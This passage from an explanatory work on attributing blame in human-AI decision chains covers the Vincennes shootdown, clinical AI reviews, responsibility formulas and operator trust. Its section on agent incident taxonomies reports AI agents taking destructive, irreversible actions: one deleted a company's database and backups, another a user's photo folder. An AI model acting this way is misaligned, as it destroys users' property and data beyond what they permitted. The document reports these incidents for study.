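Asking a few colleagues what they would have done is easier, but their answers are much weaker evidence because they know that the rail broke. A proper trial can also mislead. If every recording in it contains a crack, inspectors will soon start looking for cracks, so the investigator has to mix the important recording with as many recordings of intact rail as a normal shift would contain. Peers from the same office may also share a bad habit, such as never opening the echoes. Their agreement would count against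 a finding of operator failure, but the habit would still be dangerous, and the investigator would have to ask how it became normal.

The investigator checks the inspector's time, authority and rules last. An inspector with four seconds per rail cannot open a menu for each one. An inspector whose job is to forward the model's grades may have no authority to overrule them. Rules can also conflict, for instance when a company tells inspectors to examine every doubtful echo and to finish 900 rails in a shift.

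| Test | Result | What it points to |
|---|---|---|
| Input check | The data were wrong, missing or out of date | Input failure |
| Replay | The input was good, and the same version repeats an output that breaks the specification | Model failure |
| Replay | The output met the specification but was still unsafe | Organisational factor: someone chose or accepted a poor specification |
| Replay | The output differs from the original one | Nothing yet; check the version, the settings and random variation |
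| Screen | The system held the information but did not show it, or showed it too late | Interface failure |
| Substitution | Most peers make the same mistake on this screen but not on a clearer one | Interface failure |
| Substitution | Most peers make the same mistake on any screen | Organisational factor, such as training or an unworkable task |
| Time, authority and rules | The operator lacked one of them | Organisational factor |
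| Substitution, then time, authority and rules | Most peers act correctly on this screen, and the operator had all three | Operator failure |

More than one row can apply to the same harm. If the replay confirms that the model missed the crack, the investigator still needs the later tests to learn whether the inspector had a fair chance of catching it.

### How much of the loss came from the screen?

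An investigator may also want to know how much difference a poor screen made. Suppose the railway collects several hundred recordings of cracks that its model missed, mixes them with recordings of undamaged rail, and gives them to three groups of inspectors.

| What the inspectors see | Share of the model's errors they catch |
|---|---|
| The raw echoes, without the model's grade | 70% |
| The actual screen, with the grade in front and the echoes behind a menu | 30% |
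| A redesigned screen, with the echoes beside the grade | 60% |

Inspectors do 40 percentage points worse with the actual screen than with the raw data. The redesigned screen recovers 30 of those points. The other 10 might come from the model's grade itself, since inspectors who see "sound" may look less hard at the echoes. A report could then attribute three-quarters of the loss to the layout and one-quarter to the grade.

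That split depends on the order of the changes. Suppose a fourth group uses the actual screen with the grade blanked out, and catches 50% of the errors. Removing the grade first raises the catch rate from 30% to 50%, and improving the layout then raises it to 70%. The layout now accounts for 20 points instead of 30, and the grade for 20 instead of 10. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because the two factors interact. A wrong grade does more damage when the evidence against it is behind a menu.

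If the railway keeps the model's grades on the screen, the practical answer is 30 points, because the redesign would gain that much. If it wants to divide the cause into shares, it needs a rule for choosing one order or averaging over several orders, and that requires a formal causal model.

Competent peers using the actual screen miss seven in ten model errors, so the inspector's failure to catch the broken rail is not good evidence of operator failure. It would be better evidence if peers nearly always caught that particular crack. But small trials can't support much of this reasoning. If ten inspectors in each group saw one cracked rail, the difference between 30% and 60% would be three people, which chance could easily produce.

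### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus flying from Bandar Abbas to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's automated combat system, Aegis, combined radar, computers, displays and missile control. The crew was fighting Iranian gunboats and mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards the ship. In *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the seven minutes between detection and impact from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony.

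The input was good. The ship's radar tracked the airliner climbing steadily to 13,500 feet. The airliner's transponder, which broadcasts identity and altitude, also reported a steady climb and sent a civilian code throughout. Crew on a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same climb. Navy analysts read Aegis's outputs from the original tapes, which served as a replay, and found no anomalies. Fogarty concluded that the system "functioned as designed", and that the captain might not have fired if he had relied on its data alone. Endorsing the report, Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, added that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type.

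A system can work as designed and still have a bad display, and there is evidence that this one did. When some of the findings leaked, Time's *Blaming men not machines* gave the obvious reading in its headline, that the operators were at fault.

The belief that the aircraft was an F-14 came largely from a separate identification device, which an operator used to send a signal to an aircraft and read the code that came back. The identification supervisor selected the airliner as it left Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airfield, and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The symbol on his screen moved with the airliner, but the device continued to listen around the airfield because someone had to move its listening range by hand. Fogarty thought that a military aircraft on the ground could have replied, helped by atmospheric conditions that carried signals unusually far. The supervisor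 saw a code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s and announced an F-14. Aegis's main computer never attached that code to the airliner.

The supervisor could have moved the range himself, so his conduct is part of the explanation. But the mistake is easy to make with a device that displays a reply from one place while its user follows a symbol in another. Fogarty recommended reviewing operator training and looking for a way to make the range follow the selected aircraft.

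The altitude reports are harder to explain. They were accurate until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then a petty officer, the tactical information coordinator, began announcing that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

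The four large screens in front of Rogers and his senior officers could not show live altitude. To check it, someone had to find the number among about ten other items on a console readout. Fogarty and Crowe both cleared Aegis but wanted its displays changed. Fogarty recommended that the Navy reconsider the design so that the large screens could show altitude. Crowe wanted them to show whether an aircraft was ascending or descending, and asked for more work on presenting vital data together.

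Fogarty offered more than one explanation for what the coordinator said. Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the coordinator, under stress and convinced he was tracking an F-14, unconsciously made the data fit an attack. He might instead have read out only the range, which was falling, and his listeners might have taken it for altitude. Or he might have confused the two numbers on his readout.

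### The changed track number

Critics of the official account have proposed another explanation. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), a Navy historian's account, describes how Aegis first labelled the airliner as track 4474 and then adopted the number 4131 from the Sides. The computer gave 4474 to an American jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. When Rogers asked about 4474, he was told it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. If this account is right, the crew read the display correctly but the system had changed which aircraft the number referred to, which would be an interface failure.

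Two studies from the Naval Postgraduate School also consider this idea. *The Vincennes incident* examines swapped track numbers as one possible cause of the confusion over altitude. *Systematic analysis of complex dynamic systems*, a thesis, compares the investigation's data with an interview with Rogers and finds statistical support for his argument about a track-number problem and a second aircraft.

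Fogarty ruled out a "track crossover" because no two aircraft had held the same track number at once on the data link between the ships. That does not fully rule out Cox's account, which requires only that the number passed from one aircraft to another. Fogarty's timeline shows an operator briefly selecting track 4474 when it was 110 miles away and flying at 448 knots, close to the speed in Cox's account.

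Other entries in the timeline weaken the theory. The coordinator who reported the descent remembered the change to 4131 happening when the airliner was still more than 30 miles away. Aegis also dropped track 4474 forty seconds after the operator selected it, apparently before the reports of a descent reached Rogers. The number change could explain the wrong speed, or one wrong answer to the captain, but is less likely to explain the coordinator's repeated reports.

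A full record of the screens might have settled the matter, but investigators could not recover the console actions of Rogers, his adviser or the tactical action officer, and memory was a poor substitute. One supervisor remembered a real altitude, 7,800 feet, but placed it at the wrong time. The airliner was at that height 33 seconds after the missile hit, as it fell towards the sea.

### Would another crew have fired?

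The Sides offers a rough substitution test because its crew assessed the same aircraft as the Vincennes. Two crew members took it for a regular airliner, and the captain, Commander David Carlson, judged that it was no threat. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that he thought it had not behaved like a combat aircraft. According to Cox, Carlson did not pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information.

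But unlike the Vincennes, Carlson's ship, the Sides, had no Aegis system and was not fighting gunboats, and the airliner was on course to pass it at a distance. On the Vincennes, three others on watch supported the coordinator, although Crowe doubted that they had all reached their view independently. One officer who saw the aircraft's altitude rising jumped up and told Rogers that it might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

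Crowe and the defence secretary later watched a partial reconstruction on a mock-up of the Aegis displays. Because they already knew the outcome, they could tell that the displays were awkward but not how a fresh crew would have acted. A proper substitution test would have put crews who did not know about the incident in front of that mock-up during a simulated gunfight.

Senior officers disagreed over the check on time and authority. Rogers had known of a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds. During that time one of the ship's guns jammed, and a hard turn threw books and loose equipment off the consoles. His adviser also had to handle radio reports, which Fogarty thought made it harder for him to assess the aircraft. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, nevertheless censured the adviser, because a quick look at his console would have shown the climb. Crowe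 replied that nobody in combat can double-check every report, and the defence secretary had the censure withdrawn.

Crist and Crowe also disagreed about whether a correct altitude report would have changed the outcome. Crist thought the report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching, had not answered warnings, and could have attacked from its true altitude. If Crowe was right, correcting the altitude alone would not have saved the airliner. Fixing the identification device might not have saved it either, because he thought the crew would have treated an unidentified aircraft as hostile anyway.

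Some of the conditions existed well before those minutes. Cox reports that the head of the Navy had objected to sending the Vincennes, the first Aegis cruiser to operate in the confined waters of the Gulf. Fogarty noted that the Navy had mainly the open ocean in mind when it designed its tools for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones. Crowe defended the decision, arguing that Aegis was the best protection against Iran's Silkworm missiles. But the deployment also put the crew close to busy civilian air traffic.

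### A hospital version

Surgeons have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where they review bad outcomes together, without assigning blame, to change practice. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the format to errors and near-misses involving clinical AI. A hospital detects an event, fills in a standard form, preserves the evidence, convenes reviewers from several disciplines, and tracks the changes they order. The reviewers trace the event from the patient's data through the AI output and the screen to the clinician's action, a procedure called tool-in-loop attribution. They then classify the event on four axes.

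Patients with rheumatoid arthritis should take methotrexate weekly, and daily doses can be fatal. In one illustrative case, a 54-year-old woman sees a new doctor and asks for a methotrexate refill at 10 mg a day, as printed on her pill bottle. Her outside records give the dose but no schedule. The AI model recommends the daily refill with routine monitoring.

| Axis | Question | Methotrexate case |
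|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What exposed the weakness? | Incomplete records and a bottle that said "daily" |
| Mechanism | How did the risk arise? | The model followed a wrong outside source and missed a well-known hazard |
| Clinical pathway | How could it affect care? | An unsafe recommendation that a doctor might accept |
| Corrective action | What should change? | An automatic check of methotrexate frequency, pharmacist review, and verification of the patient's medication history |

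The five tests give a similar result. The inputs failed because the bottle was wrong and the records lacked a schedule. The model also failed to follow its instructions, which required it to name missing information and explain how that information would change its advice. An investigator who stopped at the bottle would miss the model's failure. Retraining the model alone would not be enough either, because the next doctor would have the same incomplete records.

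The case doesn't cover the interface or the operator. No doctor accepts or rejects the recommendation, so an investigator has no screen to reconstruct or conduct to compare with that of peers. Mui and colleagues want reviewers to record the interface and the user's role, but the framework has no equivalent of the substitution test, so a committee could agree that a doctor "accepted an unsafe output" without finding out whether most doctors would have done the same.

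Two clinicians applied the four axes to five cases and agreed on all 20 classifications, but this is weak evidence that the framework is reliable. The raters' initials match those of two of the paper's authors, including the lead author, who devised the framework. The cases are medication vignettes in which the model makes a fairly obvious error, and the paper prints one agreed entry per axis rather than each rater's own wording. Perfect agreement on 20 independent judgements would still be compatible with a true disagreement rate of up to about 14 percent, and these judgements are not independent because each case supplied four of them. Mui and colleagues acknowledge that the classification needs testing with other reviewers, hospitals and AI tools. A case like the Vincennes, with several plausible mechanisms and no record of the screens, would be a much harder test.

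### Classifying failures across many incidents

*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) offers a taxonomy with better evidence of agreement. It groups 695 publicly reported incidents involving AI agents, systems that act towards a user's goals with some autonomy, into 12 kinds of failure. Two of its authors independently coded 139 of the incidents. Their agreement on the 12 categories ranged from 0.74 to 0.93 on Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1. These raters were authors too, and they had revised the definitions together over more than sixteen rounds, so outsiders might agree less. But the incidents were real, and there were written criteria for separating similar categories.

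The hospital framework traces a single event to assign repairs, whereas this taxonomy describes what a person could know, see, stop or undo when an agent failed. Several of its categories correspond to results of the five tests. "Limited visibility" includes a user who asked an agent to tidy a desktop and could not see which files it was removing until it had removed a folder with about 15 years of family photographs. That would usually be an interface failure. "No timely intervention" includes a coding agent that deleted a company's database and its backups in roughly nine seconds. It would be unreasonable to blame a person for not stepping in that quickly, although someone had decided to give the agent that much access.

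Wang and colleagues also found that all 12 kinds of failure occurred both when users were involved at every step and when agents worked largely alone. They argue that the same model on the same task can fail differently depending on how much it does before a person is next involved. Replaying the model would not reveal this, because a replay leaves out the moments when a person could have looked or intervened.

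None of the 12 categories corresponds to operator failure. The closest is unhealthy dependency on an agent, but that is a habit that develops over time rather than a departure from what competent peers would do. The incidents come from public repositories that rely largely on news coverage and rarely record the interaction in detail, so the coders often could not run a substitution test, even as a thought experiment. For the same reason, the counts reflect which failures people reported, not how common each one is in use.

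## Can each party's share of the cause be calculated?

An investigator who has tested a decision chain may find that the model, the interface and the operator all contributed to the harm. People then often ask how much each contributed, because a court has to divide damages or a company can afford only one repair. Since the early 2000s, computer scientists and engineers have proposed several formulas for calculating these shares. Some measure each party's contribution to a single past event, while others estimate a person's average contribution over many decisions.

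A hypothetical example shows how to score a single event. At a drug factory, software checks the laboratory results for each batch of medicine and recommends releasing or destroying it. Three reviewers then vote. One day the software recommends releasing a contaminated batch, all three reviewers approve, and patients fall ill.

### Structural causal models and actual causes

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each variable stands for something that could have been different, such as whether the second reviewer approved. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others. In the factory, one equation might set "released" to 1 if at least two reviewers approve and to 0 otherwise. Some variables, such as whether the batch was contaminated, get their values from outside the model.

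The equations let an analyst calculate counterfactuals. To find out what would have happened if the second reviewer had rejected the batch, the analyst replaces that reviewer's equation with "rejects", leaves the other equations unchanged and recalculates the results. If two approvals are enough, the batch still goes out.

The simple counterfactual test would therefore clear each reviewer in turn, although their votes released the batch. Two computer scientists, Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, proposed a definition of "actual cause" that avoids this by letting the analyst change other things first. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, set out three conditions for an act to be a cause of an outcome:

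1. The act and the outcome both happened.
2. Under some change to other variables, the outcome depends on the act. With that change in place, the act must still produce the outcome, even if the analyst resets any of the steps between them to what actually happened.
3. The cause contains nothing unnecessary. A reviewer's approval can be a cause, but the approval together with a cough cannot.

The second reviewer's approval meets all three conditions. If the third reviewer had rejected the batch, the second reviewer's vote would have decided whether the factory released it.

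The resetting in the second condition matters when one possible cause takes effect before another can. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks accurately at a bottle, and Suzy's rock arrives first and breaks it. In a model that contains only the two throws and the bottle, both throws count as causes. A better model also records whether each rock hits. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, so once the analyst resets that step to what happened, his throw no longer breaks the bottle and is not a cause.

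### A score for each reviewer

Under this definition, an act either is a cause or is not. Chockler and Halpern add a degree of responsibility, which they define as 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the act decisive. An act that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election 6–5, each of the six winning voters is decisive and scores 1. If the result is 11–0, five other voters would have to switch to make any one vote decisive, so each voter scores 1/6.

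For the drug factory, the score depends on the voting rule.

| Approvals needed for release | Other votes that would have to change | Score of each reviewer | Sum of the three scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three (anyone can veto) | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 1.5 |
| One | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |

The last row adds up to one by coincidence. A score of 1/2 means that one other vote would have had to change before the reviewer could have prevented the illness, not that the reviewer caused half of it.

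The software also gets a score, but calculating it requires knowing how the reviewers would have responded to a different recommendation. If all three would have followed whatever the software recommended, a different recommendation would have kept the batch in the factory, and the software scores 1 under every voting rule. If they would have approved the batch anyway, it scores 0. A substitution test, in which other reviewers judge the same batch with and without the recommendation, could help show which case is closer to the truth.

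The Shapley value, a rule from game theory, produces shares that add up to the total change. To calculate it, an analyst adds the parties one at a time in every possible order, records how much each one changes the result, and averages each party's changes. In the invented railway trial, the screen's layout accounted for either 30 or 20 of the 40 percentage points that inspectors lost, depending on which change came first. The layout's Shapley share is therefore 25 points, and the model's grade has the other 15.

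The three reviewers, however, are interchangeable, so each has a Shapley value of one-third under all three voting rules. The shares add up to one but no longer show whether a single reviewer could have stopped the release. In *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024) raise another objection, that the Shapley value can assign more blame to whoever contributes more to a shared task.

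### What each party knew

The degree of responsibility ignores what people knew when they acted. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over all the situations the person thought possible, weighted by how likely the person thought each one was. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one rifle holds a live bullet, but nobody knows which. The marksman who had the bullet scores 1 for responsibility and the others score 0. If each marksman thought all ten rifles were equally likely to hold it, each one's degree of blame is 1/10.

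In another of their examples, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The doctor did not know that the drug was dangerous for such patients, so the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger, which the medical literature documents, and should have measured the patient's blood pressure. For a doctor with that knowledge, the degree of blame would be high. The formula can be applied to either state of knowledge, and the court has to choose which one to use.

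### ResQu: how much does the operator add?

Douer and Meyer think the 1/(N+1) score is of limited use for people who work with machines. Calculating it requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, but a designer wants to know how much an operator will contribute over many future decisions. The score also suits voters better than operators, who usually respond to the machine's output.

Their alternative, the Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model, uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and an event that is certain has an entropy of 0. The operator's responsibility is

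H(Z | Y₁ … Yₘ, Yₐ, Yₛ) / H(Z)

where H is entropy and the vertical bar means "given". Z is the action that the person and the machine end up taking. Y₁ to Yₘ are the machine's measurements, Yₐ is its analysis and Yₛ is the action it selected. The ratio is the fraction of the uncertainty about the action that remains for someone who knows everything the machine measured, worked out and chose. If the operator sees a single recommendation, Y, and her own choice, X, settles the matter, the formula reduces to H(X | Y) / H(X).

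Suppose a machine recommends "engage" half the time and "hold" half the time, and the operator departs from its recommendation at random in 5 percent of cases. Her choices also split evenly, so H(X) is 1 bit. Once the recommendation is known, the remaining uncertainty is

H(X | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 = 0.29 bits

Her responsibility is therefore about 0.29. Other rates of departure give these values:

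| How often the operator departs from the recommendation | ResQu score |
|---|---|
| Never | 0 |
| 1% of cases | 0.08 |
| 5% | 0.29 |
| 20% | 0.72 |
| 50% | 1 |
| Always | 0 |

The last two rows look odd because an operator who ignores the machine and tosses a coin scores 1, while one who does the opposite of every recommendation scores 0. The second operator scores 0 because anyone who knows the recommendation can predict her choice. The measure does not depend on whether an operator's departures from the recommendations make the decisions better or worse.

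The ratio also gives a score of 0 to an expert who studies the evidence independently and always reaches the same conclusion as a very accurate machine. She scores 0 because her choices are predictable from the machine's output, even though she would have acted the same way without it. Douer and Meyer are careful to call the ratio the operator's *unique* contribution. An investigator who treats the rest as the machine's contribution would credit the machine with everything on which the two agreed.

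### A simplified weapon system

Douer and Meyer applied the model to a weapon system that finds and classifies targets but leaves the final choice to an operator. In their main calculation, a fifth of the objects the system detects are targets and the rest only resemble them. The machine and the operator observe different properties of each object, such as its visual appearance and its electromagnetic signature. The result depends mostly on sensitivity, meaning how well each can tell targets from other objects.

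| Machine's sensitivity compared with the operator's | Operator's responsibility |
|---|---|
| Less than a third | Almost 100% |
| Equal, and both low | 60–80% |
| Equal, and both high | 40–60% |
| More than double | Below 20% |
| More than triple | Close to 0 |

The operator can overrule the machine in every row. Douer and Meyer conclude that keeping a human in the loop does not guarantee that the human will have much effect on what happens.

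The operator's share is larger when she and the designers disagree about which errors are worse. When the machine is three times as sensitive as the operator, her share is below 10 percent if both use similar thresholds for calling something a target. It rises to 40–50 percent if the thresholds differ more than tenfold, because she then has good reason to distrust the machine's recommendations.

These figures are calculated for an ideal operator who knows exactly how accurate the machine is and makes the best use of that knowledge. The model also leaves out time, so it gives the same score to an operator who has to approve each attack and to one who can only cancel it. In practice, the first can wait until she is sure, while the second may have only a few seconds.

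### Do people behave as the model predicts?

*Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) compared the predictions with the behaviour of 60 students, most of them engineers. The students played quality inspectors and decided whether a rectangle on a screen came from a group of intact items or from a group of defective ones, which were longer on average. A classification system advised them with a red or green signal. Half the students had an easy version of the task and half a hard one, and each student worked with both an accurate and a less accurate system.

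| Student's own accuracy | System's accuracy | Predicted responsibility | Measured responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% |
| High | High | 47% | 60% |

Three of the predictions were fairly close. In the second row, the students should have left nearly every decision to the system, but they often overruled it and did worse than if they had obeyed every signal. Douer and Meyer attribute this to the students overestimating their own ability, so a high measured score can reflect misplaced confidence.

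The students also rated their own responsibility on a scale from 1 to 7. Those with the hard task averaged 2.5 with the accurate system and 4.3 with the less accurate one, while those with the easy task averaged 3.9 and 4.9. The ratings followed the measured values quite well, but they depended most on how good the students thought the system was. The experiment supports ResQu as a prediction of how much people rely on advice, but no experiment of this kind can show whether the ratio should be called "responsibility".

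### One tank of milk, several answers

*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applies the model to the control room of an Israeli cheese factory. When a sensor reports that a milk tank is empty, the operator starts an automatic wash. About once a month, an electrical fault makes one of the 30 sensors report that a tank is empty when it still holds milk, and the wash ruins the milk.

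The factory's figures imply that one of its roughly 3,900 alerts a month is false. Checking an empty tank costs an average of 750 shekels in lost production, and washing a tank that holds milk costs 5,040. At these rates and costs, the cheapest policy is to start the wash at every alert, even when the operator suspects a fault. An operator who follows that policy always does what the sensor indicates, so his ResQu score is zero.

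The researchers then described a case to five employees. During a busy shift, while the shift supervisor is out of the room, the operator washes a tank that the supervisor filled half an hour earlier, and the factory loses about 2,000 litres of milk. One of the five, a control-room operator, thought the operator in the case had acted mostly correctly. The other four, including the finance chief and the quality manager, held him fully responsible, mainly because he had not consulted the supervisor. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, but they warn that managers may unjustly blame operators who were right to trust a system.

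The other formulas give different answers for the same tank.

| Measure | Operator's score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| ResQu | 0 | The best policy is to follow every alert |
| Degree of responsibility | 1 | The milk would have survived if he had not started the wash |
| Degree of blame, given only the alert and his own guess | About 0.002 at most | Even when an operator suspects a fault, the tank is almost certainly empty |
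| Degree of blame, given what the supervisor knew | Close to 1 | The supervisor had just filled the tank |

The faulty sensor also has a degree of responsibility of 1, since the operator can start a wash only after an alert.

ResQu's zero is an average over thousands of alerts. It is good evidence that the job gives the operator little to decide, and a manager should consider that before disciplining him. But it cannot explain what happened to this tank, because somebody at the factory knew the tank was full and a phone call might have saved the milk. Whether the operator should have made that call depends on how busy he was and what the factory expected of him.

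### Errors that the person never sees

Many systems send a case to a person only when the software is unsure. Qi and colleagues designed their causal framework for this arrangement. They compare the mixed system with one in which a person decides every case. They measure the blame for introducing the mixed system by how much it increases the probability of a wrong decision, and they reduce that blame if the system saves money or effort.

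They also sort individual errors. An error is avoidable if the person working alone would have got the case right, and inevitable if the person would have made the same mistake. They tested the scheme on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled as normal or showing pneumonia. No doctors took part; a weaker neural network stood in for the AI system and a stronger one for the human.

| Type of error | Number | Who is responsible under the framework |
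|---|---|---|
| Avoidable | 73 | The AI and whoever designed the rule for passing on cases |
| Inevitable, and the AI did not ask for help | 83 | The AI and whoever designed the rule |
| Inevitable, and the AI asked for help | 2 | The human |

The first row counts the 73 errors that arose because the case never reached someone who would have got it right. These need a different fix from errors the person made after looking at the case, and an inquiry that examined only the human's decisions would miss all of them.

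The second row is harder to accept as a finding about causes, because those 83 errors would have happened even if the AI had asked for help. Qi and colleagues admit that this result may seem counterintuitive, but defend it by judging the AI against a standard under which it should always consider asking. That standard is reasonable for designers, but it concerns duty rather than cause, and the framework uses it to assign responsibility for more than half of the errors in the table. The framework also provides no way to divide responsibility between the AI and the designer.

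In a second test, GPT-4 replaced one of two people who graded school essays. Agreement with the original grades was 0.478 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and Qi and colleagues report the remaining 0.522 as the degree of blame. This method treats the original human grades as correct, so human graders could not have received any blame.

### Decisions made in sequence

The factory's reviewers saw the software's recommendation before they voted, so they might have voted differently if it had recommended destroying the batch. An analyst who changes the recommendation but holds the votes fixed may be describing a situation that would never have arisen.

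*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) shows that the Halpern–Pearl definition can identify false causes. The decision processes in the title are a standard mathematical description of several agents who act over a series of steps, each seeing only part of the situation. In one example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's water. An assassin sees this and poisons the wine instead, and the victim dies. The definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because the victim would have lived if the bodyguard had put the antidote in the wine and the assassin had still poisoned the wine. But the assassin would have switched to the water, so the bodyguard could not have changed the outcome.

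Under the revised definition, an action can be part of a cause only if the agent would have had the same information in the imagined alternative. The analyst must also keep the set of imagined changes as small as possible. In this example, changing the assassin's action is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is not part of the cause.

The revised method also fixes a flaw in 1/(N+1). Suppose an assassin poisons the water and plans to try again if the first attempt fails. The first attempt becomes decisive only if the analyst cancels the second, so the assassin scores 1/2. An assassin with no backup plan would score 1. The revised method gives both of them 1, so planning more harmful acts no longer lowers anyone's score.

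Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on 250 simulated card games that a team of two players failed to win. Under the new rule about information, the Halpern–Pearl definition misclassified at least two of the team's 12 plays in half the games where each player had six cards. Correcting such problems changed the two players' scores by a combined total of at most 50 to 112 percent, depending on the scoring method, and by less in most games.

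In one five-round game that ended in a draw, the revised definition found 19 combinations of causes and imagined changes. The researchers ran five scoring methods on that list, using the same causal model and facts each time. As the methods used more of the list, most of the responsibility gradually moved from one player to the other. The simulations show how far the methods disagree, but there is no independent measure of responsibility for checking which one is right.

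The researchers also knew every rule the players followed and all the background facts, and their program checked every alternative. Investigators of a real harm seldom have any of these advantages. Even a perfect statistical record may not be enough, because several causal models can fit the same data yet imply different things about what would have happened otherwise.

### What the investigator still has to decide

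Someone has to build a causal model before applying any of these formulas, and small choices in the model can change the result. In Chockler and Halpern's simple model, Suzy's throw scores 1/2. In their detailed model it scores 1, or 1/2 if the analyst excludes situations in which Billy throws and misses.

The same problem arises with the Vincennes, because the scores depend on what the captain would have done with correct information, and General Crist and Admiral Crowe disagreed about that. If the false report of a descent was pivotal, as Crist suspected, it scores 1. If Crowe was right that the ship would probably have fired anyway, and if correcting both the altitude and the identification would have saved the airliner, each of those two mistakes scores 1/2. If correcting both would still not have saved it, and no other change would have made either mistake pivotal, both score 0.

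The investigator also needs a standard of proper conduct. Suppose a cleaner at the drug factory could have stopped the release by unplugging the loading machinery. In a model that includes this possibility, the cleaner's failure to act scores 1, although nobody would expect a cleaner to do that. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) reviews a refinement that takes account of what is normal or typical, which could exclude the cleaner. But someone has to decide what is normal, and a new kind of human–AI team may have no settled practice to refer to. Triantafyllou and colleagues also found that, in the bodyguard example, the refinement could leave the victim's death with no cause.

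Juries assign percentages of fault, as one did in a Tesla case, but fault depends on duties as well as causes, so these percentages don't measure causal contribution.

The formulas may be more useful for examining a design than for dividing responsibility for a past harm. Chockler and Halpern point out that a component with a degree of responsibility of 1 has no backup. With a two-vote rule, each reviewer in the drug factory scores only 1/2, so there appears to be some protection against a single careless vote. But if all three reviewers follow the software, the software scores 1, and adding a fourth reviewer who also follows it would not lower that score.

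## How does an operator's trust in the machine contribute to a harm?

The reviewers at the drug factory protect patients only if they sometimes disagree with the software, which depends partly on how much they trust it. When a person acts on a machine's wrong advice, investigators often attribute the mistake to "over-trust". In experiments, people do follow wrong advice, but they also ignore a good deal of correct advice, and some of those who make the same mistake as a machine would have made it without the machine.

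### Trust and reliance

An operator trusts a system when she expects it to do its job well, and relies on it when she acts on its output or lack of output. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industry, notes that researchers often treat reliance as a consequence of trust, but that it also depends on people's confidence in their own judgement and on how hard the task is. An operator may also rely on a system she distrusts because she has no time to check its output.

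Surveys usually measure trust as an attitude. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, tested what shapes trust in AI among officers at two US war colleges. The officers' answers cannot show what they would do with an actual recommendation.

The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Over-reliance can lead to an error of commission, where the operator acts on a wrong output, or an error of omission, where the operator misses something because the system did not flag it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes evidence of both kinds of error from aviation and monitoring tasks. The Uber operator made an error of omission, since the car's only alert came too late to use. Omissions are harder to investigate because the operator often never weighed and accepted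 an output.

The kind of complacency the NTSB saw in the Uber operator overlaps with automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output, or its silence, instead of checking other evidence. In a 2010 review that *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, Parasuraman and Manzey attributed both to how people divide limited attention. If they are right, an operator's workload may matter as much as her opinion of the machine.

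### How trust changes with use

Operators first base their trust on second-hand information, such as training, a colleague's opinion or the maker's accuracy figures, and then also on their own experience. They can reasonably expect a system that has always been right to be right again, but a clean record is weaker evidence than it feels. After 100 correct outputs in a row, the true error rate could still be almost 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level.

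The machine's record may be worse than the operator thinks. An operator who has stopped checking can't tell a correct output from an unnoticed error, so both increase her trust. Repeated false alarms reduce trust, as in Dekker's example of the VIP jet, where the pilots dismissed a warning light.

Operators trust a machine less after they see it make an error. In the early 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had people run a simulated pasteurising plant and found that trust fell when a pump malfunctioned and took several trials to recover. In 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey used the term "algorithm aversion" for their finding that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when it had outperformed a human forecaster.

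An investigator can look for the same pattern in a workplace. If operators began overriding a system after a known fault and gradually stopped over the next few weeks, their trust had probably recovered. That recovery was justified only if someone had repaired the fault.

### Doctors who receive wrong advice

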